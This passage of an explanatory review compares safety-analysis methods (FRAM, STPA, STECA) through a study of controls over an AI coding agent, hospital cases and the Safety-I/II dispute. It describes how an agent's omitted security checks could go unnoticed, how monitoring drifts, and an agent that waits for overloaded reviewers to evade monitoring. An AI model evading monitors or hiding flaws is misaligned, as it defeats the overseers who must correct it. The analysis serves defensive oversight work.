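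The agent's own code can also become the standard by which people and software judge its work. The agent reads the existing code before it writes more, and each accepted change adds to what it reads next time. After months, it may have written much of the code, documentation and tests. If the agent tends to omit a particular security check, its tests may not look for it either, and a reviewer who compares a new change with the old code will see nothing unusual.

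In the last pattern, a reviewer who reads the agent's explanation of a change before the code may look for confirmation of it instead of judging the code independently. Carlucci and colleagues argue that this can happen even to a careful reviewer with plenty of time. This pattern is the easiest of the four to test. A company could plant flaws in some changes, hide the explanation from half of the reviewers until they had given a verdict, and count how many flaws each group found.

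### The stop command that comes too late

Carlucci and colleagues also analysed the company with STPA. In one unsafe control action they found, the safety team stops the agent too late, after it has produced something harmful. The team may have recognised the danger but had to wait for an internal decision. The warning may have been delayed in a queue. Or the stop command may have worked, but other automated systems had already picked up the harmful code.

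This gives designers something specific to fix. They could authorise whoever is on duty to stop the agent without asking permission, or hold back new code until the monitor has scored it. When controls drift over six months, nobody gives a late or mistaken command, so designers have no equivalent single point to repair.

The methods overlap more than this contrast suggests. The STPA scenarios include overconfidence based on the agent's past performance, and a form of drift in which a controller has seen so many harmless warnings that they no longer act on real ones. FRAM's clearest addition was to show that one set of policies could loosen every check at once, so extra checks would provide less protection than one would expect from their number.

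A third method, Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), helps explain who might let the policies drift. Analysts use it to find missing responsibilities in an early description of a system. Carlucci and colleagues wrote such a description from AI developers' published safety frameworks and current laws, and found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. The documents describe access controls, permitted commands and restricted environments for the agent, but do not specify who keeps the rules behind them up to date. They name someone who can approve early internal use of a model, but no one who can cut that use back. Companies may well have assigned these jobs without publishing it, but outsiders can't check.

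### Limits of a model built at a desk

FRAM is meant for work as done, but Carlucci and colleagues had only documents about work as imagined. They acknowledge that they haven't confirmed whether any of the four patterns occurs. To simplify the model, they also treated reviewers' time as always available, although the drift pattern depends partly on reviewers having too little of it. Observing the work would have shown how scarce that time is.

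Hollnagel's default assumption that technology is stable didn't fit the coding agent that Carlucci and colleagues studied. The same agent can produce excellent code for one request and insecure code for the next, so they modelled it as varying as much as a person, but faster. Hollnagel's guide allows this, since its instruction is to treat technology as stable "unless there is reason to believe otherwise". But it has no standard description of how a learned system varies, so analysts have to rely more on their own judgement.

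The analysts' judgement affects the whole result. Carlucci and colleagues used a language model to suggest couplings and possible patterns, then discarded two of the patterns themselves. One was unrealistic under the company's assumed controls, and the other was ordinary software quality management. Another team could have kept different patterns.

A more serious gap is that FRAM describes people and systems doing their best in imperfect conditions. An agent trying to escape monitoring could wait until reviewers were overloaded and the risk score was late. The variations would then coincide because the agent chose the moment, and estimates based on ordinary weeks would be far too optimistic.

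A company could start to close the evidence gap with figures it probably already has. Carlucci and colleagues suggest tracking pull requests per reviewer, the time from alert to intervention, and the number and age of permission exceptions. Regulators could receive detailed figures in confidence, since publishing them might help attackers. If the number of exceptions rose, managers would know that the written policies no longer described the controls in use, although the rise wouldn't prove that the system had become dangerous.

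### FRAM models based on observation

Researchers planning assistive robots for wound care modelled the steps staff carried out in practice, because developers often design technology around textbooks and policies, which leave out the ways staff adapt to each case. *Unwritten rules of healthcare assistance for robotic systems* describes how they observed 28 treatments of surgical wounds and checked the resulting model against descriptions in the literature. The observed variations help them define what a robot would have to be able to do.

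This is a sensible time to use FRAM, because a requirement is much easier to change than a finished robot. But staff will change how they work once a robot is beside the bed, so the team would need to repeat its observations with a prototype. FRAM studies of people working with AI already in use still seem rare.

Hospitals have more experience using FRAM where no AI is involved. *Where the rubber meets the road* applies it to clinical guidelines, to find where they conflict with actual work before staff have to follow them. *Using FRAM visualisations in quality improvement projects* warns that the models can become too complex for clinicians to interpret, and notes that few health-care studies have both used FRAM to propose improvements and tested them. Even an accurate model of a ward may therefore lead to changes that don't help.

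### The dispute over Safety-II

Hollnagel contrasts two views of safety, which he calls Safety-I and Safety-II. In Safety-I, a system is safe when as few things as possible go wrong, and in Safety-II, when as many things as possible go right. Leveson, who edited a book on resilience engineering with Hollnagel and David Woods, is the best-known critic of this distinction.

Leveson (2026), in *Safety-III*, argues that hardly anyone practises Safety-I as Hollnagel describes it. Hospitals sterilise instruments before patients get infections, and engineers have tried to prevent accidents in advance for at least a century. Leveson also finds "go right" too vague to define safety. A chemical plant can meet its production quota every day, which counts as going right, while releasing more poison.

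The objection to learning from success is stronger. People who skip a step without harm come to believe that skipping it is safe, and may discover the limit only after crossing it. A hospital that studied only its uneventful nights could conclude that late breathing-rate entries didn't matter.

Leveson agrees that people's flexibility is valuable, but thinks engineers have to design for it. People can recover from an unexpected problem only if they can tell that something is wrong, get accurate information in time and have some way to act. The operators at the Fukushima nuclear plant were highly trained, but the tsunami flooded the electrical equipment they needed. Leveson also rejects the idea that limiting variation always sacrifices good outcomes, since some limits are worth their drawbacks. Airlines lock cockpit doors, for example, even though a Germanwings co-pilot used the lock to keep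 the captain out before deliberately crashing the aircraft.

Hollnagel (2017) asks how anyone can learn about safety by studying situations where it is absent. If the adjustments that contribute to an accident usually produce good results, an organisation that removes one afterwards may lose something it relied on every day. Hollnagel has also described Safety-I and Safety-II as complementary, in a passage that the Flight Safety Foundation quotes. That position is easier to defend than the claim that Safety-I is obsolete, which the hosts of the podcast The Safety of Work found in his book.

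One of Leveson's examples supports both sides. A nurse did not give a patient a medicine before surgery. The nurse had never given it in similar cases, and no harm had resulted, but this new kind of operation required it. Nobody had told the nurse, and everyone involved thought someone else was responsible. The same behaviour had led to good results and then to a bad one, as Hollnagel would expect. But, as Leveson would expect, the staff had learned nothing about the danger from the good results, and the hospital could prevent a repeat only by changing its procedures and communication. Three such events happened before anyone investigated in this way.

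Neither side has strong evidence that its approach prevents more accidents. Cooper (2020), in *The Emperor has no clothes*, criticises Safety-II for spreading without field studies to show that it works. Leveson points to the fall in aviation accidents, but much of that fall occurred under the standard safety engineering that Leveson wants to replace with newer tools, and the applications to health care are still at an early stage. Aven (2022), in *A risk science perspective on the discussion concerning Safety I, Safety II*, adds that the literature on all these approaches covers risk only to a limited degree. A manager choosing between two repairs will get little help from either side in judging which danger is more likely.

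### Choosing between the methods

Much of the dispute matters less to someone with a particular system to analyse, because the methods suit different moments in its life.

| | STPA | FRAM | Human reliability analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| When to choose it | Engineers can still change the design | People already do the work, and analysts can observe it | The task is well defined, and a decision depends on a probability |
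| What it needs | A diagram of controllers, commands and feedback | Interviews and observation | Error data, or experts' estimates |
| What it produces | Unsafe control actions, their causes and design requirements | Combinations of ordinary variation, and things to monitor | An estimated chance of error |
| What it tends to miss | How often problems will occur, and workarounds that nobody mentioned | How often problems will occur, and deliberate evasion | Errors outside the defined task, and gradual changes after the estimate |

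A hospital that is about to buy the breathing software should start with STPA, because the analysis doesn't depend on how nurses have adapted to the software and the hospital can still ask the supplier for a different design. If the hospital then has to decide whether a nurse's check is reliable enough or the pump needs an automatic cut-off, it needs an error probability, preferably from a simulation in which some of the warnings are wrong. FRAM becomes more useful once the software has been running for a few months and the night-shift staff have developed their own way of working with it.

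Carlucci and colleagues suggest a similar order for AI companies, with STECA first, then STPA, then FRAM. They ran the three methods in parallel, so the order is untested. A company whose engineers already use an agent every day might reasonably start by watching them work.

The analysts should also be ready to revise their earlier analyses. Suppose they observe that nurses silence the breathing alerts before turning a patient, because movement sets the alerts off, and sometimes forget to switch them on again. The analysts would then need to add "silence the alerts" to the STPA diagram as a control action, which could be unsafe if it lasts too long. They would also need to revise the error estimate, since they had assumed that the nurse would hear the alert.
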